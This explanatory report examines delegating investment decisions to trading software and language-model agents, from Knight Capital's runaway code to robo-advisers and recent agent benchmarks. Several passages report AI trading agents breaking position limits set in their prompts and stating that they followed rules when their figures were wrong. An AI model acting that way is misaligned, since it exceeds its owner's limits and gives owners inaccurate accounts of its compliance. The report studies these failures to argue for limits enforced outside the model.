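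In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. On 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and, without a working counter, kept sending orders long after it had filled the original ones. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

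Knight's staff had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to SMARS and to the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's $2 million limit, so the person watching had to know it already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from. The limit wasn't connected to the order system, and the orders continued.

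Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. With SMARS still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

According to the SEC, either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for dealing with the emails could have prevented the disaster. Knight's periodic reviews had also missed the danger. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test. It fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

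The case is good evidence for reviewing software before it trades, but weaker evidence for monitoring. If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute, so the firm would have lost about $50 million even if someone had understood the fault and disconnected SMARS within five minutes. An order system that enforced the $2 million limit automatically would not have needed anyone to understand the fault first.

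### Can looking more often make decisions worse?

The problems described so far come from people reviewing too little or too carelessly. Defenders of delegation argue that careful, frequent review can itself lead to bad decisions.

A share fund with an expected return of 9 percent a year and a standard deviation of 20 percent will lose money in about 33 percent of years, 45 percent of months and 49 percent of days, if its returns follow a bell curve and each day is independent of the last. An owner who checks the fund daily is therefore more likely to see a loss at each check than one who checks it yearly.

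This matters because most people are loss averse, meaning they dislike a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Suppose a bet has equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100, and each dollar lost feels 2.5 times as bad as a dollar gained feels good. The bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25 to the person, so they refuse it. If they see only the combined result of two such bets, the outcomes are a gain of $400 (25 percent), a gain of $100 (50 percent) and a loss of $200 (25 percent). Together these are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so the person accepts. Economists call this combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion".

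Experiments support the theory. Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, found that people took less risk the more often they evaluated their returns. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), the investors who got feedback most often took the least risk and earned the least money. Other laboratory experiments have found the effect in professional traders as well as students.

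The effect also appears when people trade with each other. In *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment* (Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters, 2003), participants who received less frequent feedback and had fewer chances to change their investments paid significantly higher prices for risky assets. Researchers dispute how far this carries over to real markets. *A Stress Test of Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) notes recent evidence that the effect may occur only in highly artificial settings.

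People who checked less often in these experiments did take more risk, which supports one part of the case against delegation. But the risk was variability, and it often came with higher returns. Daily checking may therefore leave an owner with decades to invest short of their goal, though nervousness about losses could help an owner who needs a house deposit next year.

Myopic loss aversion comes from evaluating gains and losses, so an owner can avoid some of this problem by checking only turnover, leverage and distance from the mandate. The owner could do this every week without seeing whether the account is up or down. Robinhood's activity feed makes this harder because it shows trades together with profits and losses.

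### What happens after an alert

Alerts seem to affect trading differently depending on what they draw attention to. When a large fund platform in Taiwan offered free price alerts, the 932 investors who turned them on saw their performance fall by about 2 percent a year relative to those who never did. Overtrading may have been one reason. But these investors had chosen to use the alerts and tended to be speculators, so the alerts may not have caused the whole decline.

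Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied a robo-adviser for employees' savings plans that sent an alert when a portfolio had moved too far from its target. The robo-adviser couldn't trade by itself, and savers could ignore it. Subscribers logged in more often and traded more. After the alerts, they also stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), TSE Reflect's summary of the research, reports that savers who rebalanced usually did what the robo-adviser proposed.

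A price alert gives the owner a reason to trade but no standard for judging whether the trade is sensible. An alert about distance from a target includes that standard. The notification an owner gets after an agent's trade falls between the two because it reports the trade without comparing it with the mandate.

Bianchi and Brière also calculated what the savers would have earned if the robo-adviser had rebalanced automatically. The savers' returns would have been only slightly higher on average, so keeping them in charge cost them little, but their judgement didn't improve returns either. A slow savings plan is a favourable setting for human approval, because a delay of a few days rarely makes a decision much worse.

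### One trading agent, with and without approval

Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work or from people making their own investment choices. The closest thing to a direct test is *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026), which describes one agent that traded US shares and options with simulated money at live prices. Fixed rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170", triggered most of its trades. Every night a Claude model reviewed the day and could propose changes to those rules.

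For two and a half weeks in August 2026, the model's nightly proposals needed Zhang's approval. Zhang approved four of the six. For the next five weeks, the software applied proposals automatically if they passed technical checks. The model changed its strategies 56 times in that period, and the checks rejected none of the changes.

Both proposals that Zhang rejected had also passed the checks. Shares had risen beyond the prices at which the agent was allowed to buy, and the model proposed adding a purchase near the current price. Zhang believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. The rejections show that a person can contribute a view that software checks don't contain. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so it is unknown whether waiting was the better decision.

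The median approval decision took 8.8 hours, and one that fell over a weekend took more than 80. That delay may be acceptable for a change of strategy, but an order could easily become out of date while it waits.

Zhang kept reviewing the model's rules after removing the approval step. The model added 19 rules without approval, and Zhang later deleted 11 of them through the agent's chat, where changes still needed approval. The median time between adding and deleting a rule was eight days. Some deletions may have been part of a wider reorganisation, so the deleted rules weren't necessarily bad. But any that were bad could trigger trades for about a week before Zhang deleted them.

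An owner who only approved orders would probably have missed two of the most serious faults, because neither produced an order to approve. For several days, all four of the agent's live strategies had the status "draft", so the software wasn't monitoring them and their stop-losses (rules to sell after a set fall in price) couldn't trigger. Every screen displayed the strategies as normal. On another occasion, the broker's system returned a reply without an order number, and the software recorded trades that had never taken place. Zhang found both problems by hand, the second by reading the trading journal.

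The model's review also caught a mistake that Zhang had missed. One strategy expressed its position limits in percent but its target as a decimal, so a limit meant to stop purchases at 12 percent of the account allowed any amount. The model flagged this on its first night of proposals, and Zhang approved the correction.

Zhang designed the system, was its only user and is the person whose judgement the paper examines. The two periods also came one after the other in different market conditions, and Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. Zhang knew of no earlier published account of the same live trading agent running both with and without human approval. The premise that human review makes trading agents less risky therefore has only indirect support. A direct test would give many accounts the same agent and mandate, require approvals or scheduled reviews for a random half,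 and compare turnover, departures from the mandate and largest losses between the two halves.

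## When automation lowers risk: comparisons with people who trade for themselves

Defenders of automation compare an unreviewed program with an account owner who trades alone. They expect the program to do better because it doesn't panic, get tired or keep a losing share to avoid admitting a mistake. If its rule is to sell after a 10 percent fall, it sells at that point whether the market is calm or crashing.

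### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained sooner than investments that have lost. Suppose an investor bought two stocks, ROAR and HMNI, at $50 a share. ROAR now trades at $60 and HMNI at $40, and the investor needs cash. Many people would sell ROAR, because selling HMNI would make the loss final. But the purchase price doesn't affect how either stock will perform, and in a taxable US account selling HMNI would usually save tax.

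Researchers measure the effect with a subtraction:

disposition effect = percentage of gains realised − percentage of losses realised

Realising a gain or loss means closing the position. Suppose a trader is ahead by $1,000 on some positions and behind by $1,000 on others. If the trader closes positions with $280 of the gains and $170 of the losses, they have realised 28% of the gains and 17% of the losses. The disposition effect is the difference, 11 percentage points.

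Professional traders in Copenhagen showed an effect of about that size. In *Human vs. Machine*, Liaudinskas (2022) studied trades made on the city's stock exchange in 2016 and 2017. By the end of an average day, human traders had realised 28 percent of their gains and 17 percent of their losses, an estimated effect of 11.5 percentage points. Trading programs had realised 34 percent of their gains and 33 percent of their losses, an estimated effect of 1.5 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

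The exchange labels each account as human or algorithmic, so Liaudinskas didn't have to guess. The study covered only accounts that traded their firm's own money and bought and sold the same share several times a day. Liaudinskas left out 14 programs that traded faster than the fastest person, who made a trade every 54 seconds on average. The main comparison used the remaining 44 people and 30 programs that traded at least once every ten minutes. Both groups traded about €4.1 million a day, with average portfolios of about €1 million. They didn't differ significantly in the number of trades, in how long they held positions or in how much they concentrated on favourite shares.

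People and programs that trade similar volumes may still use different strategies. People bet on price reversals, buying after a fall or selling after a rise, in 56 percent of the cases Liaudinskas examined, compared with 50 percent for programs. Anyone who trades this way will sell winners and keep losers, whether or not they feel regret.

To test whether psychology played a role, Liaudinskas compared colder and warmer mornings, since weather can affect people's moods but not computer code. After the first hour of trading, the human traders' disposition effect was 9.6 points on mornings colder than the month's median and 2.1 points lower on warmer mornings. The difference faded by noon, and the programs showed no such pattern. This is fairly good evidence that psychology causes part of the disposition effect, though the weather accounts for only a small part of the gap between people and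 programs.

The habit also seems to have cost money. Liaudinskas calculated that traders with a clear disposition effect would have saved about 0.09 percent of the value of their losing positions by the end of the day, before trading costs, if they had closed them all at 1 p.m. Compounded over the roughly 250 days a year that the exchange is open, this comes to 26 percent. Liaudinskas reports 40 percent because the calculation there uses 365 days.

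Individual programs varied a good deal. About a third of those in the comparable speed range had a statistically clear disposition effect, the same proportion as among people, although the effect was generally much larger in people. Of the 22 fastest programs, 11 had the effect. All 11 spent most of their time betting on price reversals, and they earned about as much as the other 11. A program that sells winners first may therefore be following a deliberate and profitable strategy rather than copying a human mistake.

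These traders were professionals, mostly at banks, and the programs came from firms with the money to test them. A private investor may use a much worse program, but may also have worse trading habits than these professionals.

### Who gained from robo-advice

Robo-advisers are a closer comparison for ordinary investors. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied customers of an Indian broker that introduced a portfolio-building tool. The results depended on what the customers owned beforehand.

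Customers who had held only a few stocks (fewer than five, in the 2018 draft by D'Acunto and colleagues) bought others, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Customers who had held more than ten became hardly any better diversified. They traded more after adopting the tool, but their average performance didn't improve. Those extra trades look like overtrading unless they served another purpose, such as reducing risk.

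*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)* (Butt, 2019) reports that the tool made both groups less prone to the disposition effect and to chasing recent winners, but did not eliminate these habits.

Customers chose whether to use the tool, and those who did had more money and traded more actively than those who didn't. Like the investors who moved from telephone to internet trading, they may already have wanted to change how they invested.

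D'Acunto and colleagues used the broker's marketing calls to separate the tool's effect from customers' prior wish to change, as Kalda and colleagues note. Whether a customer picks up the phone on a given day is partly luck, and customers who picked up were more likely to join. If their portfolios then improved more than those of customers who missed the call, the tool is a more likely cause than a prior wish to change. The method isn't perfect, because people who answer calls during the day may also have more time for their investments.

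Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* that a robo-adviser at a large retail bank in Germany led clients to take significantly more financial risk. The same clients also diversified better, held less of their money in domestic investments, moved towards index funds and paid lower fees.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a client keeps 60 percent of an account in cash and 40 percent in one German share with a standard deviation of 30 percent a year, so the whole account has a standard deviation of 12 percent. A robo-adviser moves the client to 30 percent cash and 70 percent in a broad share fund with a standard deviation of 20 percent, which raises the account's standard deviation to 14 percent. If the share and the fund are both expected to earn 7 percentage points a year more than cash, the account's expected gain over cash rises from 2.8 to 4.9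 percentage points a year. The standard deviation rises by a sixth, but the expected gain over cash rises by three-quarters, and the client can no longer lose 40 percent of the account because one company goes bankrupt.

That is probably an improvement for a client saving for retirement, but it may not be for one who needs the money next year, even though the new portfolio is more efficient by every measure in the study.

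Rossi's *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* found that the clients who gained most from a service that took about six months to move their holdings to a new allocation had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or traded often. Clients with expensive, actively managed funds also gained. All of these clients had an obvious problem that a simple rule could fix. An experienced investor who already owns a few low-fee funds and seldom trades has much less to gain.

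### Trading programs in Indian retail accounts

A robo-adviser chooses the rule for its clients, whereas users of retail trading platforms usually choose their own. On one Indian platform, a user can pick some shares and tell the software to buy 100 of each when the price rises above its recent average, then sell after a gain or loss of 5 percent. The user can test the rule on past prices before switching it on.

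*When Human Meet Algorithm* (Ghosh, Li and Zhang, 2025) uses trading records from India's National Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Because the exchange requires brokers to tag every algorithmic order, the study could compare a person's automated trades with the trades the same person made by hand in the same period. This removes many of the differences between people who adopt trading software and people who don't.

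| | By hand, year before adoption | By hand, year after | Automated, year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the next 10 trading days, relative to the market | −0.30% | −0.26% | −0.15% |
| Standard deviation of daily returns | 2.28% | 2.36% | 2.26% |

Automated trades did better than manual ones but still trailed the market. In the year after adoption, the gap between automated and manual trades was 0.11 percentage points, which would amount to about 2.75 percent a year for someone whose money was always in such trades. The returns cover a fixed ten days, regardless of when the investor sold. They also leave out commissions and the monthly fees that some platforms charge, and a monthly fee could cancel the whole advantage for someone with a small account.

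The reduction in volatility is small, though statistically clear because the sample is huge. Automated trades were about 4 percent less volatile than the manual trades the same people made after adopting automation, and only about 1 percent less volatile than the manual trades they made before.

Users of algorithms averaged 150 trades a year, compared with 44 for all retail investors, and the medians were 75 and 7. These totals include manual trades, and Ghosh and colleagues report trade counts rather than turnover. The figures therefore can't show whether the software made people trade more or mainly attracted people who already traded more.

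After adoption, investors' disposition effect fell by 2.5 points from an average of 26. Their tendency to sell the best-performing share in the portfolio fell proportionally more, by about a third. The drop in the disposition effect is small given that Copenhagen's programs average near zero, probably because the Indian figure covers the whole portfolio. Someone who automates purchases but still decides by hand when to sell can keep the habit.

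Investors with the strongest initial biases improved the most. This is consistent with software correcting human mistakes, but also with regression to the mean, in which unusual behaviour tends to become more ordinary without intervention. Only 25 percent of the investors with the weakest initial disposition effect reduced it further.

Older, female and less wealthy investors, and those with few holdings, gained more from automation than others. But the people who used it most were young men. Women made up only 17 percent of users, and by 2019 investors who had been under 35 in 2012 accounted for more than 60 percent of retail algorithmic trading. The average benefit in the study could understate what other groups would gain, if early adopters resemble people who haven't adopted it yet.

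The comparison has two weaknesses. Investors chose which trades to automate, and they may have given the software the easier ones, such as trades in large and stable companies. Many also quit early, especially after poor results, so the later averages give more weight to people whose programs were doing well. About 20 percent never made a second automated trade, and half had stopped by the eighth.

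### When the software copies another person

Copy trading also removes the owner's hesitation, but the software does whatever another person does. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants traded in an experimental asset market. The journal version reports that they took significantly more risk when they could see how successful others had been, and more still when they could copy those people directly.

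A ranking by past success can produce this result even if nobody has any skill. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 traders hold something that is equally likely to gain or lose 5 percent in a month, and the other 100 make bets that are equally likely to gain or lose 60 percent. After a month, about 50 of those 100 will have gained 60 percent and will be at the top of the ranking. A newcomer who copies any of them takes on twelve times the typical trader's variability and has no higher expected return.

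In the experiment, information alone increased risk-taking before anyone could delegate, and the option to copy increased it further. An app that displays the most profitable traders or AI agents could therefore raise risk-taking even among customers who place every order themselves.

### AI agents against human traders

Language-model agents have done worse against human traders than the programs in Copenhagen or India did, although the evidence on the agents is thinner. Barton and colleagues compared DX Research Group's futures fleet with people trading on Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices the fleet used. The figures cover a few days ending on 15 August 2026.

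| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over 4 days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time a position stayed open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| New positions that bet on a rise | About 78% | About 60% |
| Accounts ahead over the week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |

The gap in winning trades could be due to chance. The agents' 353 trades weren't independent, because positions opened on the same day rise and fall with the same market. Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Treating the trades as independent gives a range of about 36 to 46 percent around the agents' 41 percent. Correcting for the dependence widens it to roughly 28 to 54 percent, which includes the human figure.

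The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a falling market would have hurt them more. That probably can't explain the whole nine-point gap, because bets on falling prices would have had to win about 50 percentage points more often than bets on rising ones.

A win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins. A trader who wins 41 percent of the time comes out ahead if the average gain is 50 percent larger than the average loss. The share of accounts in profit is more informative, and the agents were much further behind on that measure.

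However, the human benchmark may overstate how well people trade. Barton and colleagues drew it from the exchange's leaderboard and included only traders with between $1,000 and $100,000. People who had lost nearly everything would have dropped out of that range, and others may have left the exchange. The benchmark's size is also unclear, since Barton and colleagues describe a sample of 1,961 traders but count 4,828 accounts in the weekly comparison.

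Most of the agents traded simulated money, which affects the comparison in both directions. The same trades would have done worse on the real exchange, but customers may also have tried riskier strategies than they would have used with their savings.

The poor week wasn't isolated. No customer was in profit when DX Research Group checked on 12 July. The longer record shows that the fleet lost money, but without a human benchmark for that date, we can't tell whether its customers would have done better by hand. To find out, a comparison like the Indian one could have each customer trade part of an account by hand and leave the rest to an agent.

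### What agents did in the 2020 crash

A crash is the easiest place to check the claim that programs don't panic, and in Wang's simulation of 2020, the agents traded much as a frightened investor would have. They cut their shareholdings from 69 percent of their money at the peak to 14 percent at the bottom. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had reversed only about half of that cut.

 

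Alarming news doesn't seem to have caused the selling. When Wang ran two of the models again without any headlines, they went from 95 percent in shares at the peak to 8 percent at the bottom, compared with 90 to 11 percent with headlines. Across all three periods, after bad news about a company, agents sold 31.4 percent of the shares they held, and 31.2 percent when Wang hid the news. The agents were probably reacting to falling prices and to the harness's labels for the state of the market, which remained in the prompt.

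Selling did protect the two models during the fall. They lost about 16 percent from peak to bottom, while the market lost a third. A $10,000 investment would have fallen to about $6,600 in an index fund and about $8,400 with the agent, so an owner who had to withdraw the money that day was much better off with the agent. But the market regained everything by August. An agent that kept an average of 30 percent in shares during the recovery would have ended with about $9,700, while the index investor was back at $10,000.

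The agents also avoided the disposition effect, or something close to it. Every model that traded actively was more likely to sell shares that had fallen far below their highest price of the past year. This didn't help them, because the shares they sold beat the index fund by an average of 0.32 percent over the next five trading days.

Wang's simulation had no human traders, so it can't show whether people would have sold even more at the bottom. It did include five simple trading rules, tested on the same shares with the same costs.

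| Total return | 2026, rising market | 2022, falling market | 2020, crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following trends | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Betting on quick reversals | +4.9% | −8.6% | +6.3% |
| Buying 20-day highs | −6.5% | −15.1% | +27.6% |
| Buying dips to the 50-day average | +1.1% | −4.2% | +2.2% |
| Buying after positive headlines | +2.0% | −16.3% | +23.4% |
| AI models, worst to best average | −0.6% to +8.1% | −8.4% to +1.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
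| Index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Trend following beat every model's average in 2020 and 2026. Part of its success came from Wang's list of shares, which favours past winners. The other rules did less well, and in 2022 three of the five lost more than the worst model did on average.

### Does it matter whether the rule is fixed in advance?

Automation could lower risk when it follows a rule fixed in advance, and raise risk when it has discretion over what to buy and how much to stake. This distinction might explain most of these results. People can write a rule while they are calm and test it before risking money, whereas discretion leaves the decision until prices are already moving.

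The programs in Copenhagen and India, the robo-advisers, copy trading and the futures fleet all broadly fit this pattern. The fleet also provides evidence from within a single system. In 43 percent of its closed positions, the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favour within a day, yet the agents closed about half of those positions at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculate that a fixed exit rule would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, although none of the rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable.

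But the Indian study compares automation with the same investors' manual trades, while the fleet's benchmark is a group of strangers from a leaderboard. Some of the apparent advantage of fixed rules could come from that difference. The Copenhagen programs also may not all follow fixed rules, because the exchange's label covers any software that sets the details of an order automatically, including software that adapts.

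Fixed rules don't always lower risk. Knight Capital's runaway software followed fixed rules, and a private investor can write a dangerous rule too. Suppose a program bets $100 at even odds and doubles the stake after every loss. No panic is involved, and the program usually wins back its losses within a few bets. But six losses in a row, which happen once in 64 attempts on average, cost $6,300 and leave an account that started with $10,000 unable to cover the next bet of $6,400.

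Discretion doesn't always raise risk. None of the agents that Wang allowed to borrow did so. In Hansen and Lee's laboratory market, language models ignored their own information less often than finance professionals did. The German robo-adviser lowered risk only if risk means poor diversification, since its clients' investments became riskier overall.

These exceptions suggest that what a rule says matters at least as much as whether it was fixed in advance. Capping each holding at 5 percent and forbidding borrowing limits the damage from a bad decision, whoever makes it. But a rule that doubles the stake after a loss puts more money at risk each time it is correctly applied.

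Even with a sensible fixed rule, the owner still decides when to switch the software on. In India, young men used algorithms more when the market had risen over the previous two years and less when it hadn't. The software may have followed its rule perfectly on each trade while its owners bought into rising markets and left falling ones. Delegation could even make quitting easier, because an owner who would never sell a losing share may be willing to switch off the program that bought it. Liaudinskas cites research by Chang, Solomon and Westerfield in which investors who had delegated to fund managers showed a weaker or reversed disposition effect, perhaps because they could blame the manager for the loss.

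## Limits that do not depend on review, and who answers for losses

An owner can restrict an agent without checking each trade. Suppose the owner wants at most 10 percent of an account in any one company. They can write this in the prompt and rely on the model to obey it. They can set a hard limit, which the model can't exceed, by having the order system refuse any purchase that would take a holding above 10 percent. Or they can set a trigger that pauses trading and messages them when a holding passes 10 percent.

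A hard limit works even if the model does not follow its instructions and the owner does not respond. A trigger also works when the model does not follow its instructions, but someone has to answer the message it sends, and Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a single agent's proposals.

How hard a limit is depends on where it is enforced. If an owner uses a program on their own computer to check each order, an agent that can edit files there could change the program. Robinhood's separate account is a firmer limit because the agent can't trade money the customer hasn't put there. The customer could still lose more than the deposit, however. Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

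In the memecoin fleet, the sliders and typed strategies only shaped the prompt. According to Barton and colleagues, the software itself enforced a maximum trade size, a maximum slippage and a list of permitted tokens, and the agent couldn't withdraw money or change its own settings. But the maximum trade size could be anywhere from 5 to 100 percent, and at 100 percent it restricted nothing.

Checks outside the model also catch technical errors, though a trade can pass all of them and still be a bad one. In a separate test of how reliably models built blockchain transactions, newer models raised the success rate from 87 to 96 percent, and outside checks raised it to 99.9 percent.

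### Do agents obey limits in the prompt?

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran five models as trading agents for 30 days with simulated money at live prices. Every four hours, each agent could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. In one version, the prompt contained rules, including a limit of 15 percent of the account in any one asset, and forbade the agent to break the hard rules. A program checked each decision afterwards.

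GPT-5.4 broke the 15 percent limit 31 times per 100 decisions, and Qwen3-Max broke it 36 times. Pass rates for the hard rules ranged from 61 percent for Qwen3-Max to 89 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The agents usually remembered the rule, but following it meant adding each new order to what they already held and allowing for price changes, and they often got the calculation wrong. Qwen3-Max also tended to treat the 15 percent limit as a target, as the memecoin agents had done with 33 percent. A holding of exactly 15 percent breaks the limit as soon as its price rises faster than the value of the rest of the account.

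Before each trade, the agents had to list the rules they had checked and say whether they had passed, but they still broke rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88 percent of the time, but its explanations were poor and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. An agent's statement that it followed the rules is therefore weak evidence that it did. Profit is no better as evidence, since GPT-5.4 passed only 68 percent of the time but gained about as much as DeepSeek, with both between 5.7 and 5.8 percent.

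Asking for a calculation also failed in the futures fleet, where stating the distance from liquidation didn't change position size. Barton and colleagues conclude that the limit has to be in the order system.

Cai and colleagues' *OpenPM*, by contrast, found no breaches when five models proposed portfolios limited to 10 percent in any one company and 20 companies in total. The largest holding was exactly 10 percent in 24 of the 90 proposals.

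Two models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, took part in both tests, so the difference probably lies in the task. In *OpenPM*, each model built a portfolio from cash in one step and only had to avoid writing a number above 10. An agent that manages an existing account has to track positions that change between decisions.

The *OpenPM* software also capped purchases of thinly traded shares. This cap was hidden from the models, and a hidden limit can only be enforced outside the model. The software had to cut holdings back in 37 of the 90 cases, and the two weakest models accounted for 33 of those.

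### What each kind of limit can stop

| | A hard limit can | A trigger can call the owner when | A person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrading | Cap the value of orders each month | The agent uses half the month's allowance in a week | Whether a trade within the cap is worth its cost |
| Strategy drift | Refuse assets that aren't on a permitted list | Holdings stay outside their target range | Whether the reasons for a trade match the mandate |
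| Concentration | Cap each position, each industry and leverage | The account falls by a set amount | Which holdings are likely to fall together |

Position caps do little against overtrading. In *OpenPM*'s daily test, the software kept every portfolio within its position caps, but Qwen3-Max replaced its portfolio about 22 times in two months. It returned 7.4 percent before trading costs and 4.8 percent after, while an index fund returned 5.8 percent.

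A badly chosen rule can encourage overtrading. The rules in *LIVEMACE* included a preference against doing nothing for two or more decisions in a row (eight hours or more). Grok 4.20 went against this preference 64 times per 100 decisions, and GPT-5.4 did so 46 times. When there was no clear reason to trade, an agent that went against it may have served its owner better.

A list of permitted assets would have blocked the 165 trades that Hygentra's agents made in undeclared currencies. It would not correct an agent that fails to sell old holdings, because a hard limit can't make the agent place an order. That kind of drift calls for a trigger based on how far the holdings are from the mandate. Neither method would detect an agent following a deleted strategy if its trades are otherwise permitted.

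A trigger can also send risky orders to a person, though most alerts may be false. Barton and colleagues tested a small model that read each order after the agent had written it and flagged the riskiest tenth. It would have caught 71 of the fleet's 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method that used ordinary measures such as volatility. A reviewer would have had to examine roughly 640 orders to find those 71, and would not have seen the other 134 liquidations.

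Limits also depend on up-to-date account data. In one *LIVEMACE* run, a fault left the account showing the old positions after Gemini 3.1 Pro had traded. The agent treated its order as delayed and repeated it several times. An order system that checked a position cap against the same outdated record would have approved each repeat, so such a system also needs to count the orders it has already sent. In another run, a response from Grok 4.20 requested 1,363 calls to essentially the same function. The harness limited the problem by capping the number of calls and removing duplicates, but the run never produced a complete record.

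### Automatic exit orders

An automatic exit order closes a position without another decision from the agent, either after a set loss (a stop) or after a set gain (a target). In Barton and colleagues' calculation, placing a stop at a 2 percent loss and a target at a 4 percent gain when the position opened improved the futures fleet's average result by 39 basis points, or about $20 on a $5,000 position. The margin of error ran from 21 to 57 basis points.

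Roughly 60 percent of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation, where the exits would have saved an average of 717 basis points each. The average gain on the other positions was 17 basis points.

Exit orders prevent some large losses but don't create an edge. If a price is equally likely to take a small step up or down at any moment, it will reach a 2 percent loss before a 4 percent gain two-thirds of the time. The average result is then:

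⅓ × 4% − ⅔ × 2% = 0

Agents with no edge break even on average before fees, so fees of 5.5 basis points per side leave them with an average loss of 11 basis points per position. The best of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried came close to this, losing an average of 9.5 basis points per position. The margin of error ran from a loss of 25 basis points to a gain of 8, so that rule might have broken even.

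Stops probably work less well than these results suggest, because the simulated accounts traded at the quoted price with no slippage. In a real market, a share bought at $50 with a stop at $49 might close at $49.50 and open the next morning at $45 after bad news. The stop order would then sell the share at about $45, and the owner would lose 10 percent instead of 2.

When Barton and colleagues widened the stops for the most volatile quarter of positions, results worsened by 69 basis points per position. This happened even though a 2 percent stop also looks too tight for the fleet's most volatile assets, whose prices typically moved 1.75 percent in an hour. One likely reason is that the positions were already too large, so a wider stop allowed larger losses. Barton and colleagues recommend that the order system reduce leverage automatically as volatility rises.

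Exit orders also have to be in place before they are needed. In one 48-hour period, the fleet's agents opened 35 positions, and 24 of them had no protective order because the system had reached a quota for such orders and didn't try again. A safer design would open the position and place its exits in a single request, so that if one part fails, the other fails too.

### A bad month in a $10,000 account

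Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 and sets these limits:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Position | No purchase may take one company above 20 percent of the account. |
| Leverage | No borrowing. |
| Trading cost | $5 a month. |
| Drawdown | If the account closes 8 percent or more below its highest close, the agent may buy nothing until the owner replies to a message. |
| Review | The owner checks the account on the first day of each month. |

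The order system can't measure a trade's cost in advance, so the owner converts the cost budget into a limit on the value of orders. At 10 basis points per side, a monthly budget of $5 covers $5,000 of purchases and sales combined. That is enough to replace a quarter of the portfolio each month, a turnover of 3 a year. If spreads double in a crisis, the same orders will cost $10.

The account begins the month with $1,000 in each of eight chip companies and $2,000 in cash.

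| Trading day | What happens | Account at the close | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Prices are flat. Each day the agent sells $500 of one company and buys $500 of another. | $9,995 | None, but the $5 is now spent |
| 6 | The agent tries the same kind of swap. | $9,995 | The cost limit refuses it |
| 10 | Chip shares fall 4 percent. | $9,675 | None |
| 11 | They fall 4 percent again. | $9,368 | None |
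| 12 | They fall another 4 percent. | $9,073 | The drawdown limit blocks purchases and messages the owner |
| 13–21 | They fall a further 10 percent. The owner doesn't reply. | $8,366 | The agent still can't buy, but the account keeps its shares |

The cost limit takes effect first, but it saves the owner very little. If the agent had made the same swap every day until the end of the month, it would have spent another $16, whereas falling share prices cost about $1,630.

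The software checks the 8 percent drawdown limit only at the close, so the limit takes effect when the account is already down 9.3 percent. It prevents the agent from putting the remaining $2,000 into falling shares. But it doesn't sell anything, so the account loses another $707 while the message waits.

The position cap never blocks an order, because no company comes near 20 percent of the account. If these shares have the correlation of 0.6 used earlier, holding all eight spreads risk only about as well as holding one and a half independent shares. A 40 percent cap on any one industry would have halved the month's loss if the rest of the account had held its value. To apply that cap, someone would have had to decide which companies count as chip companies.

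The ban on borrowing doesn't block an order either, yet it matters more than any other limit in the table. If the agent had borrowed enough to hold $20,000 of the same shares, it would have lost about $4,075 that month, or 41 percent of the account. A review on the first day would also have helped, because 80 percent of the money was already in one industry before prices fell.

### When limits do harm

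Stops and drawdown rules can trigger a sale at a low. If the drawdown limit had triggered a sale of every share on day 12, the owner would have avoided the later $707 loss. If the shares had risen 10 percent instead, the owner would have missed a $707 gain. An automatic sale makes most sense for an owner who can't afford a further fall, and least for one who can wait years for a recovery. Identical stops in thousands of accounts can also add to a crash, as mass liquidations do.

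A cap can block an exit the owner needs. The written policy in *LIVEMACE* limits any single order to 20 percent of the account, so closing a position worth 60 percent takes at least three orders. After a 5 percent daily loss, the policy also cancels all active orders and suspends the agent for the rest of the session. Taken literally, this rule would cancel any stop orders protecting the remaining positions.

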